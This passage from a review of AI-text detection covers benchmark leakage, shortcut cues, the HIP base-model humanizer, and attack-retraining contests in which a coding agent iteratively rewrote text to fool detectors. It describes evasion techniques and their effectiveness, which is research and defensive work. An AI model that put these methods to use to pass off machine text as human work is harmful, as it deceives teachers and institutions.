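The detector handled unseen misspellings well in all three domains. With unseen synonym swaps, it caught roughly 89% of AI-generated news stories but only 12% of AI-generated Reddit posts. Robustness to a new attack evidently depends on the kind of text as well as the attack.

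Averaged over all 11 attacks, the detector scored 0.930 on news, 0.895 on reviews and 0.775 on Reddit, compared with 0.741, 0.791 and 0.649 for Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector with no such training. Some of that advantage may come from the other attacks in the training data. The 64 training texts also came from the same domain as the test, which would help with or without attacks. Khan and Andrews didn't train a version without attacks or one with all 11, so their results don't separate these effects.

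*WaveDetect* (2026) compares the two ends of the scale, *d*₀ and *d*₂. A detector trained on RAID's unattacked texts did fairly well against the 11 attacks, and one trained on the whole dataset did considerably better. This supports the finding that published attacks are useful for training, but it doesn't show whether the second detector is more robust in general or only familiar with each attack.

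*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) tested detectors trained on DIPPER's paraphrases against paraphrases by GPT-5.1, a much newer model. Their performance fell, but their AUROC stayed above 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one. It covers all possible thresholds, including ones with more false positives than any school would accept, so a high value doesn't guarantee good detection at a low false positive rate. Shill and Nandi's *Attacking Only Half the Data* found that paraphrasing the AI texts with DIPPER raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.854 to 0.935 but lowered its detection rate at 1% false positives from 74% to 68%.

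Some attacks can be undone without training a detector on them. Shill and Nandi used a simple cleaning step to remove invisible characters, which restored 97% of the affected documents exactly, and all nine of their detectors then performed as they had before the attack. Cleaning can't undo a synonym swap, because the original word is gone. Swapping synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. A single average over RAID's 11 attacks therefore combines problems that a few lines of code can fix with problems that remain difficult.

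### When the test becomes training data

Dugan and colleagues predicted in 2024 that developers would specialize in the attacks RAID covers and that published accuracy figures would again be too high, even if developers never trained on RAID's texts. For example, a developer who tries ten designs and keeps the one with the best RAID score has fitted the detector to RAID without training on it.

RAID is also often used more directly. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) trains its detector on 398,834 AI texts from RAID's labelled portion, covering all the attacks, and also uses RAID as its main test of robustness. The result therefore measures performance on attacks included in the training data, and on language models from 2024 or earlier. This isn't test-set leakage if the training and test texts are different.

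Hidden labels prevent the most direct form of leakage, which is training on the test answers. But the hidden texts went through the same 11 attacks as the public ones, so developers can still train a detector on the attacks it will be tested against.

The human half of the test is also less secure. Its texts come from public collections, and the organizers of the shared task linked to those collections so that teams could train on more human writing. A detector trained on the test's human texts would probably give them unusually low scores. The search program would then set a lower threshold, which more AI texts would exceed. Dugan and colleagues considered this unlikely to have affected the results, because the test contains only a tiny share of those collections.

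New attacks can restore a benchmark's value, and the RAID team planned to release updated versions. After each update, developers have to run their detectors again before anyone can compare old and new scores. An attack tests robustness to the unknown only while developers have no samples of it, so organizers need to test detectors before publishing the attack. The monthly humanizer leaderboard that Wang and colleagues analysed gets new attacks whenever a company changes its product.

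### Detectors that are right for the wrong reason

Even without leakage, a detector can score well by learning differences that have little to do with authorship. In RAID, only the AI-written recipes had numbered steps. When Dugan and colleagues removed the most obvious of these differences and retrained a detector, its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Voznyuk and Grabovoy in which line breaks alone distinguished human from AI text in several collections of scientific writing.

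*DetectRL* (2024), another public benchmark, has 134,400 AI texts and 100,800 human ones, most of them altered by attacks. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (Dingfelder and Riess, 2025) found simple giveaways in 98.5% of DetectRL's texts from the language model Claude. Some texts began with a chatbot's introduction, and in others Claude had refused the task. Detectors trained on this data relied on the giveaways, which made them easier to fool. Dingfelder and Riess released a cleaned version of the dataset, and direct attacks on detectors became harder after the cleaning.

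DetectRL also has a labelling error, which Shill and Nandi traced to the step that split the data into training and test sets. In one test set, 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled human were AI-written, as were 10,847 of the 32,574 in the matching training set. A detector that correctly flagged those texts would be scored as wrongly flagging human writing. Khan and Andrews also tested their detector on DetectRL's ready-made sets, so the error may have affected their results.

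If only AI texts are altered, a detector can appear to work by picking up the attack. Human writing can also contain invisible characters or odd spacing, for instance after formatting. Shill and Nandi applied the same attacks to human and AI texts, with each threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. One simple statistical detector flagged 95% of AI texts with invisible characters, but also 98% of human texts with the same characters. Cleaning the texts first brought the share of human texts flagged back to 1%. Across two datasets and nine detectors, attacking only the AI texts seemed to improve AUROC in 39 cases. No significant improvement remained in any of these cases once the human texts were attacked too.

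Removing one shortcut, such as length, isn't enough to make a detector generalize. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) matched human and AI answers by length to within 20%, much as Pangram does with its mirrors. The language models it fine-tuned as detectors reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on the dataset they were trained on, but all of them did worse on a different one.

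### Use by evaders, and newer datasets

RAID has also supplied training data for evasion. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained an evasion tool on 11,757 pairs built from human texts in RAID and MAGE, a similar public dataset. They did not use RAID's attacks in training, and its human texts were already available elsewhere, so withholding RAID would probably have done little more than inconvenience them.

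RAID contains no output from commercial humanizers. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smaller dataset, Humanize-16K, to fill that gap. It has 8,000 human texts, 4,000 AI texts and 4,000 humanized versions of AI texts. The AI texts come from six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are newer than those in RAID but have since been superseded.

Only 765 of the humanized texts came from the commercial tools Humbot, BypassGPT and Undetectable AI. Hired editors rewrote another 250, changing more than half of each text. Language models produced the remaining three-quarters, following instructions to vary the wording or imitate a human sample. Detectors' overall scores on the dataset therefore depend mostly on how well they detect text rewritten by prompted language models.

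At a 1% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 81% of the AI texts before humanizing and 31% afterwards. Bao and colleagues' own method also scores a simplified version of each text and a version with its subject replaced. It caught 84% before and 44% afterwards. Fast-DetectGPT caught most of the texts that people had edited by hand, but often missed the output of the commercial tools.

Bao and colleagues released the data and code. The dataset has only 765 commercial samples, compared with RAID's millions of texts, but detector makers can use it to get output from three humanizers without subscribing to them. It also links AI texts to their humanized versions, so humanizer makers could use it too.

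## The 2026 base-model study, published with its code and data

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. They first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. The result, called a base model, can continue a passage but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow requests. They then train it on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, which produces an instruction-tuned model like those behind ChatGPT. Some developers, including Meta with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen, let anyone download both versions.

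In May 2026, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported that two leading commercial detectors classify most base-model text as human-written. They also released a rewriting tool that exploits this.

### What the detectors missed

The team cut 256 human passages and 256 AI passages to their first sentences, had each model continue them, and submitted only the continuations to GPTZero and Pangram. Each detector returns a probability that a person wrote the text. With human-written openings, the base version of Llama-3-8B averaged 96.7% on GPTZero and 98.8% on Pangram, while the instruction-tuned version averaged 30.3% and 17.1%. Qwen3-8B showed a similar gap. Both models also showed a similar gap with AI-written openings, though scores were slightly higher with human-written ones.

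These are average probabilities, not detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, so they can't be compared directly with the RAID results.

The two versions of Llama-3-8B share their first and much longer stage of training. If the detectors recognized machine authorship in general, both versions should have scored low. Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond mainly to patterns that models acquire during instruction tuning. To check this, they trained the instruction-tuned models further on ordinary educational web pages, with no paraphrasing and no detector. The models' continuations regained much of the lost human score.

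*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) similarly found that Llama base models use grammatical constructions at rates closer to human rates than instruction-tuned models do. The detectors may therefore be responding to a real difference in style that many machine-written texts don't show.

### The rewriting tool and what it does to meaning

A base model on its own strays from the assignment, so Xu and colleagues built HIP (Humanization by Iterative Paraphrasing), which lightly trains a model to paraphrase and then runs it over a text repeatedly. HIP does not use a detector. With each pass, the text's human score tends to rise and its meaning drifts further from the original.

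The team had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rate how much meaning survived on a scale from 0 to 10. After ten passes, an article about the Carolina Panthers' football season scored 3, and the rewrite called the quarterback the head coach. The ratings can be too high. A news story about police officers who built a "crime scene" out of sand scored 9 after ten passes, although the rewrite had changed the date of an unrelated criticism of London's police from 2016 to November 2018 and added that someone had filmed the officers.

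The sample texts also make the evasion results harder to interpret. Both detectors gave the Panthers article a 100% human score before HIP was applied, so at least one of the 256 AI test passages already evaded detection. After ten passes, a sample mathematics abstract still scored 0% human on Pangram but 99.9% on GPTZero.

*Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) later measured the damage on practical tasks. Dhingra and Pruthi ran HIP on 100 answers per task from Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, and scored them with Pangram 4. In the table, quality means coherence for stories. For the other tasks, it means the share of answers fully supported by the source document, the share that followed every instruction, or a score against a medical checklist. Pangram's AI score runs from 0 to 1.

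| Task | Quality before | Quality after ten passes | AI score before | AI score after ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Answers from a document | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Following exact instructions | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Health questions | 0.70 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

HIP did the most damage to texts that depended on details. Almost none of the answers based on a document stayed faithful to it, and most of the texts with exact requirements no longer met them. HIP damaged stories less, but Pangram 4 still gave them a high AI score. A student could use HIP more safely on a reflective essay than on a lab report.

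### What the release contains

Xu and colleagues released the code for training and running HIP, the training and evaluation data, and model adapters. An adapter is a small file of changes to a model's weights that a user applies to a separately downloaded model.

| Released item | Value to a detector maker | Value to an evader |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Can rewrite a whole training database and repeat the attack on newer models | Can build a new version of the tool from another model |
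| 11,757 training pairs | Little, since they contain no humanized text | Can train a rewriting model on them directly |
| Model adapters | Can produce samples of HIP's output without training anything | A working tool, given suitable hardware |

The pairs favour evaders more than one would expect from their number. Each pair contains a human passage and GPT-5-nano's paraphrase of it. Pangram already makes similar pairs with its mirrors, so it would learn little from another 11,757. A humanizer company gets filtered pairs in which every paraphrase has passed a check for preserved meaning. A detector maker has to run the adapters or the code to learn what HIP's output looks like.

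The company could also have made its own set cheaply. The whole project, which trained many models besides the best one, used about 300 GPU hours and about $200 of OpenAI services. Model size mattered little above 4 billion parameters, so an evader doesn't need a large model. The adapters therefore matter most to people who can run a model but can't train one.

Detector makers and evaders could both use the finding even without these files. Detector makers can download a base model and generate as much text as they want. Evaders learn which models to start from and can skip much of the testing. Testing was the most expensive part of the study, and the team's use of GPTZero and Pangram would have cost about $11,000 at list prices.

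Withdrawing base models from download sites wouldn't remove the problem, because HIP also worked when Xu and colleagues started from instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. It failed on GPT-4.1-nano, which customers can fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. That model kept the meaning, but its human scores soon fell and stayed low. The team suspects that OpenAI mixes in its own extra training, but couldn't check. Pangram's 2025 attack on its own detector started from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, so it may have understated what an evader could do with an open model.

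### Older tools against the same detectors

The team also tested four other evasion methods against GPTZero and Pangram. Asking a language model to paraphrase had little effect. SilverSpeak, which swaps letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, raised Pangram's human score slightly and barely affected GPTZero. StealthRL, a paraphraser that its developers had optimized against open-source detectors, was not usefully effective against either detector. Only DIPPER, released in 2023, still offered a worthwhile trade-off between preserving meaning and evading detection, and HIP did considerably better.

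StealthRL's failure is some evidence that secrecy helps. GPTZero and Pangram keep their models private, so an evader who practises on open detectors may learn tricks that don't carry over. But the commercial detectors also have far more training data, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Secrecy didn't stop HIP, which worked on both companies' detectors without using either in training, because it exploits a weakness they share.

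Detectors can undo SilverSpeak's letter swaps by cleaning a text before checking it, but they can't undo a paraphrase this way. Pangram had trained on DIPPER's output and caught nearly all of it in its own 2025 test, but DIPPER still had some effect in the 2026 test.

That test may have been unusually hard for the detectors, since the team ran the paraphrasers on each text up to ten times. When Dhingra and Pruthi applied DIPPER to Claude Opus 5's answers, apparently only once, Pangram 4's average AI score fell only from 0.774 to 0.767. Pangram seems able to detect text after ordinary use of DIPPER, though this took years to achieve and may not hold for repeated use.

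### The argument for publishing

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse HIP, but argue that the risk already exists in practice, that detector companies can adapt to known attacks, and that diagnosing the weakness will help researchers build better detectors.

There is good evidence that the weakness predates the paper. In January 2025, Masrour and colleagues at Pangram wrote that they didn't train on base models because such models write noticeably worse and people seldom use them. This gap in Pangram's training data was therefore public 16 months before HIP appeared. Xu's team reported how often base-model text passed the detector and provided a way to turn a chatbot's essay into such text, neither of which was in the Pangram paper.

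The claim that the risk already existed is also in tension with the claim that HIP outperforms earlier methods. If it does, releasing HIP added to what evaders could do. How much it added depends on how well commercial humanizers already worked, and the team didn't test them. Undetectable AI got past Pangram almost every time in Karr and colleagues' test of academic abstracts, so some paying customers may already have had a tool as good as HIP. But that test came three months after HIP's release, so it can't establish what was available in May.

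Detector makers can use the base-model comparison and the web-page experiment to see where their training data is sparse. Both are useful for this without adapters that anyone can download. Releasing the code does, however, let other researchers verify the result and test new detectors against the same attack without rebuilding it.

The first detailed follow-up produced another attack. Dhingra and Pruthi say they based their idea partly on HIP. Their system, HALO, has an AI agent assemble its answers largely from a base model's output. In its strongest setting, it cut Pangram 4's average AI score from 0.77 to 0.25, while average quality fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. It also raised the cost of an answer by up to 30 times. They recommend that detector makers add base-model text to their training data, so the study also contributes to the diagnosis. But evasion had already improved within four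 months of Xu's paper.

### What the companies knew and what they changed

GPTZero and Pangram supported Xu's study with research credits, so they had some contact with the team, but that doesn't mean they received the results early. The paper mentions no advance notice, and there is no known public record that either company received any. Such notice, which is customary for software flaws, would have let them generate samples and start retraining before the adapters went online.

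The paper doesn't name the detector versions it tested either. GPTZero has criticized this omission in other studies, since a score means little unless readers know which version produced it. The omission matters more here because Xu's results could come from before or after either of two updates. Epoch AI, a research group, tested a GPTZero model dated 11 May 2026, and Pangram released version 3.3 that same month.

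Detector companies can adapt to new chatbots. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested Pangram 3.2 in March, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. That version labeled 66% of the new model's scientific abstracts fully human, although nobody had tried to disguise them. Version 3.3.2 did much better, presumably because Pangram had added GPT-5.4 text to its training data. Pangram also reported that version 3.3 was three times better than its predecessor on an internal set of texts from chatbots told to evade detection.

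According to Dhingra and Pruthi, Pangram acknowledged in August 2026 that base-model text is outside its detector's scope. Even so, when they ran Pangram 4 and the previous version on the same base-model texts, Pangram 4 labelled somewhat more of them AI or mixed.

| Text | Pangram 3.3.2 | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5's own answers | 84% | 83% |
| Text from the base model OLMo-2-32B | 11% | 16% |
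| HALO's answers | 11% | 36% |

Pangram 4 flagged no more of Claude's ordinary answers than the earlier version had, so it wasn't simply flagging more of everything. But most of the HALO texts it caught were health answers, in which the agent had written more of the words itself. The smaller rise for OLMo-2 better shows how well Pangram 4 detects base-model text, and it still missed 84% of the OLMo-2 texts.

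Dhingra and Pruthi also had six base models continue 30 openings each. Pangram 4 labelled 14 of Qwen3-8B's texts AI or mixed, 10 of Llama-3-8B's, 3 of Gemma-3-27B's and 1 of OLMo-2-32B's. The Llama result may not show progress from the 98.8% human score in Xu's study, because Dhingra and Pruthi used different openings, written by an AI agent. Larger models' texts were generally harder to detect. Qwen's developers mixed a lot of AI-written text into its first stage of training, which may be why its texts were the easiest to detect. If other developers do the same, newer base models may also become easier to detect, though evaders can keep using the old ones.

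Detection also depends on the kind of text. When OLMo-2-32B answered health questions with two doctor-written answers in its context, Pangram 4 gave its answers an average AI score of 0.85. Base-model text therefore doesn't always pass as human, even when the model is given human-written examples.

So for Pangram, the gap had narrowed at most slightly by September. Dhingra and Pruthi didn't test GPTZero or Pangram 4.1, the newer version that *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) used in November.

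### Why the obvious fix could accuse more people

A base model learns to imitate human writing, and the better it does this, the fewer differences a detector can use. A detector maker could easily add base-model text to its training data and label it "AI", but this would push the detector to treat features that also appear in human writing as signs of a machine.

Suppose a stock chatbot phrase appears in 30% of chatbot essays and 0.1% of student essays, so a detector can flag it with little risk. Now suppose the detector also flags a rambling, repetitive style that appears in 6% of base-model texts and 2% of student essays. Using that style alone, it would miss 94% of the base-model texts and wrongly accuse 2% of the students. Weak writers and people writing in a second language would probably make up a large share of those wrongly accused.

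Pangram has already had a milder form of this problem. Masrour and colleagues left low-quality humanizers out of training because including them raised false positives, and they also objected to base models partly because of poor writing. More recently, Pangram noticed that version 3.3 flagged slightly more human text run through Google Translate, although its overall false positive rate had fallen.

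Pangram has a lot to lose. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 control web pages from before AI writing became common. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would have flagged about 200.

Whether retraining is worthwhile also depends on how many people use base models to evade detection. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 20 of them rewritten with a tool like HIP. If retraining catches 15 more of those 20 but raises the false positive rate by 0.2 percentage points, it also flags about 20 more honest students. If 500 of the essays were rewritten with such tools and retraining caught the same additional proportion, it would catch 375 more and flag about 19 more honest students.

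Neither Xu and colleagues nor Dhingra and Pruthi trained a detector on base-model text, so the rise in false positives is unknown. A company could test this by training its detector with and without such text and setting both versions to the same low false positive rate on student essays. If the version trained on base-model text then caught more text from base models it had never seen, Pangram's reason for leaving such text out would be much weaker.

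## What happens when a detector retrains after every attack

A detector retrained on a published evasion method can learn to catch the method's output, but evaders can then test the new detector and change the method. Computer scientists study such contests as strategic classification, in which people learn how a classifier behaves and then alter what they submit to get the result they want.

### The detector moves first

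Dalvi and colleagues modelled the problem in 2004 as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, pointed out that both sides sometimes want the same result, as when a good student applies to a good college. In their version, a player called the Jury publishes a classifier *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. A second player, the Contestant, can change an input *x* into *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and picks the *y* that maximizes

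*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

The Contestant gains 2 points by turning a rejection into an acceptance, so it changes a rejected input only if some version the Jury would accept carries a penalty of less than 2 points. The Jury succeeds when its verdict is correct for the original input.

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. Parents who know this can buy more books. Suppose the school wants children from homes that started with more than 100 books, and parents will buy at most 49 to get a child in. If the school anticipates this and requires 150 books, it admits exactly the children it wanted.

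That remedy works poorly for AI detectors. Just as families with 101 to 149 books have to buy more to get in, honest writers would have to edit their own prose until it passed a stricter detector, and most wouldn't know they needed to.

Evasion takes time and money and damages the text. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where removing a malicious link would defeat the spam's purpose. An essay has no such link, so an evader can change nearly any sentence as long as the meaning survives. The Jury can easily approximate the best classifier for some cost functions, but Hardt and colleagues proved that the problem is computationally intractable in general, a result that *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates.

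Keeping the classifier secret offers only limited protection. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot about the classifier from its verdicts alone.

### How well any detector can do

An evader's chances also depend on how much human and AI writing overlap. Balanced accuracy is the average of two numbers, the detection rate *d* and the share of human texts that a detector correctly passes, 1 − *f*, where *f* is now the false positive rate. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Kevin Ren, Manish Raghavan and Nikhil Garg give an upper limit for it:

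balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance between human and AI writing. For any set *S* of possible texts, a human text and an AI text each have some probability of belonging to *S*. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities that any choice of *S* can produce. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

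A detector flags some set of texts, so *d* − *f* is the difference between the probabilities that AI and human texts fall in that set, which can't exceed TV. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + *d* − *f*) / 2, so it can't exceed (1 + TV) / 2.

Suppose every text has one of four styles:

| Style | Human texts | AI texts | AI texts after humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 30% |
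| C | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 40% | 20% |

Before humanizing, styles C and D together make up 70% of AI texts and 30% of human ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the two style distributions is therefore 0.4, and no detector that uses only style can exceed 70% balanced accuracy. After humanizing, TV is 0.1 and the limit is 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Even the 70% would help a school little, because reaching it means flagging 30% of human texts. To keep false positives at 1%, the detector could flag only one in ten texts of style D and would catch 4% of the AI texts.

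The limit applies to one text at a time. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) cites a proof that detection can be reliable, given enough samples, unless human and AI writing are exactly alike. In the example, about 400 of 1,000 unhumanized AI texts would be in style D, compared with about 100 of 1,000 human texts, so the two sets would be easy to tell apart.

Retraining cannot get a detector past the limit, but detectors often fail well before they reach it. When Ren and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the same language model's output, balanced accuracy was nearly always above 89%, even on single sentences. The detectors did much worse on text from sources that were not in their training data. One trained on abstracts by Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the sentences written by another open model, gpt-oss-120b.

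A detector can fit its training data perfectly and still miss a humanizer's output. For example, a detector might score texts from 0 to 100, with all human training texts below 40 and all AI ones above 70. Any threshold between 40 and 70 would then classify every training text correctly. If a humanizer's output scores between 50 and 60, a threshold of 45 catches all of it and a threshold of 65 catches none, but nothing in the training data favours one over the other. A real detector combines far more features, so many more boundaries would fit its training data. An evader who can check texts against the detector can look for places where its boundary is wrong.

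### Three rounds of attack and retraining

Ren and colleagues simulated the contest with abstracts of scientific papers from 2020. The language model gpt-oss-120b wrote an AI counterpart of each one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, played the evader. It wrote instructions for the language model to rewrite the AI abstracts, checked which rewrites the current detector classified as human, and revised the instructions until the detector, on average, rated the rewrites more likely human than AI.

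The agent first attacked Pangram. Pangram's detection rate was 96% on plain AI abstracts and 27% on the rewritten ones, counting an "AI-assisted" verdict as half a detection. Its balanced accuracy figures imply that it flagged none of the human abstracts in either test.

The team couldn't retrain Pangram, so it switched to its own detectors, built from a small language model, DistilBERT. Before each round, the team trained a new detector on labelled AI text from all earlier rounds, and the agent then attacked that detector. Even with this training, the detector in the third and last round caught only 49.2% of the rewritten sentences.

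The agent tried 10 sets of instructions before it got past Pangram, but needed 15 in the second round and 35 in the third. Approaches that had worked earlier stopped working, and the researchers had to change how they directed the agent. But this is one run of three rounds, and the first target was a commercial product while the later ones were small research models, so the numbers don't measure how much harder each retraining made the detector to beat. Even 35 attempts require little human labour when an agent makes them.

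The rewrites mostly kept the meaning of the original abstracts. GPT-5.5 compared 100 rewrites from each set of instructions with their originals and flagged few additions or omissions, with one exception in the third round. The rewrites preserved meaning better than HIP, which often damaged texts that depended on details.

These results seem to conflict with the claim in *DAMAGE* that training on some humanizers protects against others, but the two papers tested different kinds of attack. Masrour and colleagues mainly tested existing humanizers, whose makers had not designed them to beat the new detector. Ren and colleagues used adaptive attacks, designed against each detector in turn. Researchers who study image classifiers also distinguish between these two kinds of attack. Training on published humanizers may well help a detector maker catch more customers of other humanizers. It also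 makes a new attack harder to find, but someone who can keep checking texts against the detector can still find one.

Pangram's largely unsuccessful attack on its own detector doesn't contradict this, because Pangram trained its humanizer only once, while Claude Code got new verdicts after every attempt.

### Training against a simulated evader

A detector maker can train against simulated attacks without waiting for real ones. Hu and colleagues trained a detector called RADAR together with a paraphrasing model built to evade it. The paraphrasing model rewrites AI texts and is rewarded when the detector gives the results a high probability of being human-written. The detector then trains on human texts, the original AI texts and the new paraphrases. Training alternates between the two models until the detector stops improving on a separate set of texts.

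Hu and colleagues tested the result on text from eight language models. The table gives the average AUROC.

| AI text | RADAR | Best of six other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Not paraphrased | 0.856 | 0.904 |
| Rewritten by RADAR's own paraphraser | 0.922 | 0.820 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.857 | 0.651 |

RADAR was much better than the other detectors at handling a paraphraser it had not trained with, though it did even better against the one it had trained with. It was slightly worse on ordinary AI text. This weakness may be avoidable, because in a test with one language model, giving AI texts a little more weight in training improved results both with and without paraphrasing.

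The protection didn't last, and RADAR did no better than chance against the newer humanizer in Wang and colleagues' 2026 test. Joint training also leaves the developer with a better evasion tool. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the paraphraser's writing higher after training than before.

In *OUTFOX*, Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023) had two copies of ChatGPT, an attacker and a detector, learn from each other without any retraining. The attacker received essays along with the detector's verdicts on them, then wrote new essays meant to pass as human. The detector received ten labelled examples before judging each essay, and these could include the attacker's essays. The researchers tested this on essays by American school students in grades 6 to 12.

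| Attacked examples shown to the detector | OUTFOX essays caught | DIPPER paraphrases caught | Human essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 66.2% | 1.2–1.4% |
| DIPPER paraphrases | 20.8% | 79.6% | 1.4–1.8% |
| OUTFOX essays | 69.6% | 72.4% | 2.2–2.8% |

Including three attacked essays among the detector's ten examples nearly tripled its detection of the OUTFOX attack. If newer detectors could learn this way, even a tiny published sample would be useful as soon as it was released. DIPPER examples gave no protection against OUTFOX, though OUTFOX examples helped somewhat against DIPPER. The detector's false positive rate also roughly doubled when its examples included OUTFOX essays. Koike and colleagues ran only one round, so the attacker had no chance to respond to the improved detector.

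Retraining a detector on one evader's outputs may not protect it even against another evader trained with the same method. In *GradEscape*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to evade detectors, then retrained a detector on 200 of its outputs, which reduced the share of its texts that evaded detection to 11.0%. When they trained a second evader with the same method, 71.2% of its texts evaded the retrained detector. They attribute the difference to randomness in the evader's training.

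Code is more useful to a detector maker than a fixed set of samples, because the company can train many evaders and learn from all of them. But people trying to avoid detection can use the same code just as easily to train a new evader. In their ethics statement, Meng and colleagues write that only the first author has access to the code, but elsewhere in the paper they release it publicly, along with four trained evaders aimed at commercial detectors. They argue that the companies have since updated their services.

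Meng and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no samples of the attack. They had a language model rewrite every text in the training data, both human-written and AI-written, before training the detector, and rewrite each new text before checking it. The rewriting removes an evader's small changes, so the detector judges mainly by content.

With this defence, fewer than 20% of attacked texts evaded detection on one dataset and fewer than 10% on the other three, except when GradEscape attacked one of those three. But the defence also removed differences that had protected human writers.

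| Dataset | False positives without rewriting | False positives with rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GROVER | 14.8% | 64.3% |
| HC3 | 0.6% | 10.0% |
| GPTWiki | 3.4% | 10.4% |
| GPA | 1.2% | 1.8% |

A school would hardly accept a detector that flags 10% of honest essays, though Meng and colleagues describe the loss in detection quality as subtle. They didn't report how much evasion the defence prevents once the detector's threshold is raised to bring false positives back down.

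### Adapting to texts as they arrive

The retrained detectors in the three-round experiment were always one attack behind. Ren and colleagues therefore also tried test-time adaptation, in which a detector keeps learning from the unlabelled texts that people submit to it. Their main method works as follows:

1. The detector maker gathers texts known to be human and of the same kind as the submissions.
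2. It collects a batch of submissions without knowing who wrote any of them.
3. A program estimates what share of the batch is human, sets aside that share of the texts, choosing those that look most human, and provisionally labels the rest "AI".
4. The detector trains to separate the trusted human texts from the provisional AI texts. The program then repeats the estimate and the training several times.
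5. The updated detector judges submissions of the same kind.

The retrained detector should pass as few submissions as possible while still passing all the trusted human texts. Nobody has to identify the humanizer or label the submissions to do this. Suppose a batch contains 600 human texts, 300 plain AI texts and 100 humanized ones. A detector that passes 690 of them, including all 600 human texts, is missing 90 AI texts. If a change to the detector lowers the total to 650 and it still passes every trusted text, it has probably caught 40 more. The total can't fall below 600 unless the detector flags writing that resembles the trusted texts.

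In mathematical terms, the share of the batch that passes is

*λ*_H + *λ*_A *m*_A + *λ*_h *m*_h

where *λ*_H, *λ*_A and *λ*_h are the shares of human, plain AI and humanized texts, and *m*_A and *m*_h are the proportions of the two kinds of AI text that the detector misses. The smallest possible value is *λ*_H, which the detector reaches only when it misses nothing. The proof assumes that some detector can separate human from AI text perfectly, so it gives no guarantee where they overlap.

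The results for the last round were as follows. The false positive rates follow from the reported balanced accuracy.

| Detector | AI sentences caught | Human sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on labelled text from earlier rounds | 49.2% | about 11% |
| Adapted to unlabelled text from the current round | 99% | about 10% |

The comparison shows the advantage of adapting last. The adapted detector had trained on unlabelled samples of the attack, while the other had trained only on earlier attacks. Claude Code could also beat the adapted detector when the team held the batch of submissions fixed. A detector that wrongly flags one in ten human-written sentences is far from ready for use in schools, although judging whole documents should be easier than judging single sentences.

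Test-time adaptation needs many submissions, and the AI texts among them have to resemble one another. Ren and colleagues mention two professors who asked their students to admit using AI. Unusually many of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize". One such reply would prove nothing, but dozens suggest a common source. This kind of evidence is available to a company that serves thousands of schools but not to a teacher with a single essay. A humanizer that gave each customer a different style would weaken the evidence.

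The detector needed only a small amount of text from a new attack in the batch to learn it. But in the three-round experiment, AI wrote 75% of the sentences in the batch. At a school where 1% or 5% of essays are AI-written, the same method would have much less AI text to learn from, and Ren and colleagues didn't test such a low share.

The trusted human texts have to match the honest submissions. In the experiment, both came from the same collection of abstracts. If a school's trusted texts were all by native speakers, the detector could misclassify essays by students writing in a second language as a new kind of AI text. It could also misclassify essays from a class that had learned the same template, because they would resemble each other as a language model's outputs do.

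Text known to be human-written is also becoming outdated, because text published since 2022 may be AI-written. To measure the effect, Ren and colleagues trained ordinary detectors only on human abstracts from 2010. The detectors wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from that year and 26.6% of those from 2020, before AI writing could have been a factor. A version of test-time adaptation that started from known AI text and learned human writing from the submissions wrongly flagged about 10% in both years, but it was worse at catching AI text.

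An attacker could also deliberately contaminate the incoming texts. Ren and colleagues mention this possibility in a single clause but didn't test it. Submitting large amounts of text in a chosen style might lead the detector to label honest writers' work in that style as AI-generated, or to label more AI text as human. The detector's maker could test each updated version on a fixed set of human texts before using it. This would catch a general rise in false positives, but not a rise limited to a group missing from the set.

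Frequent retraining would also make verdicts harder to contest. Turnitin's occasional updates can already give a draft and a final submission different scores. If a detector changed every day, a student appealing a verdict would need the company to have kept the version that scored the essay.

### How long an ordinary update takes

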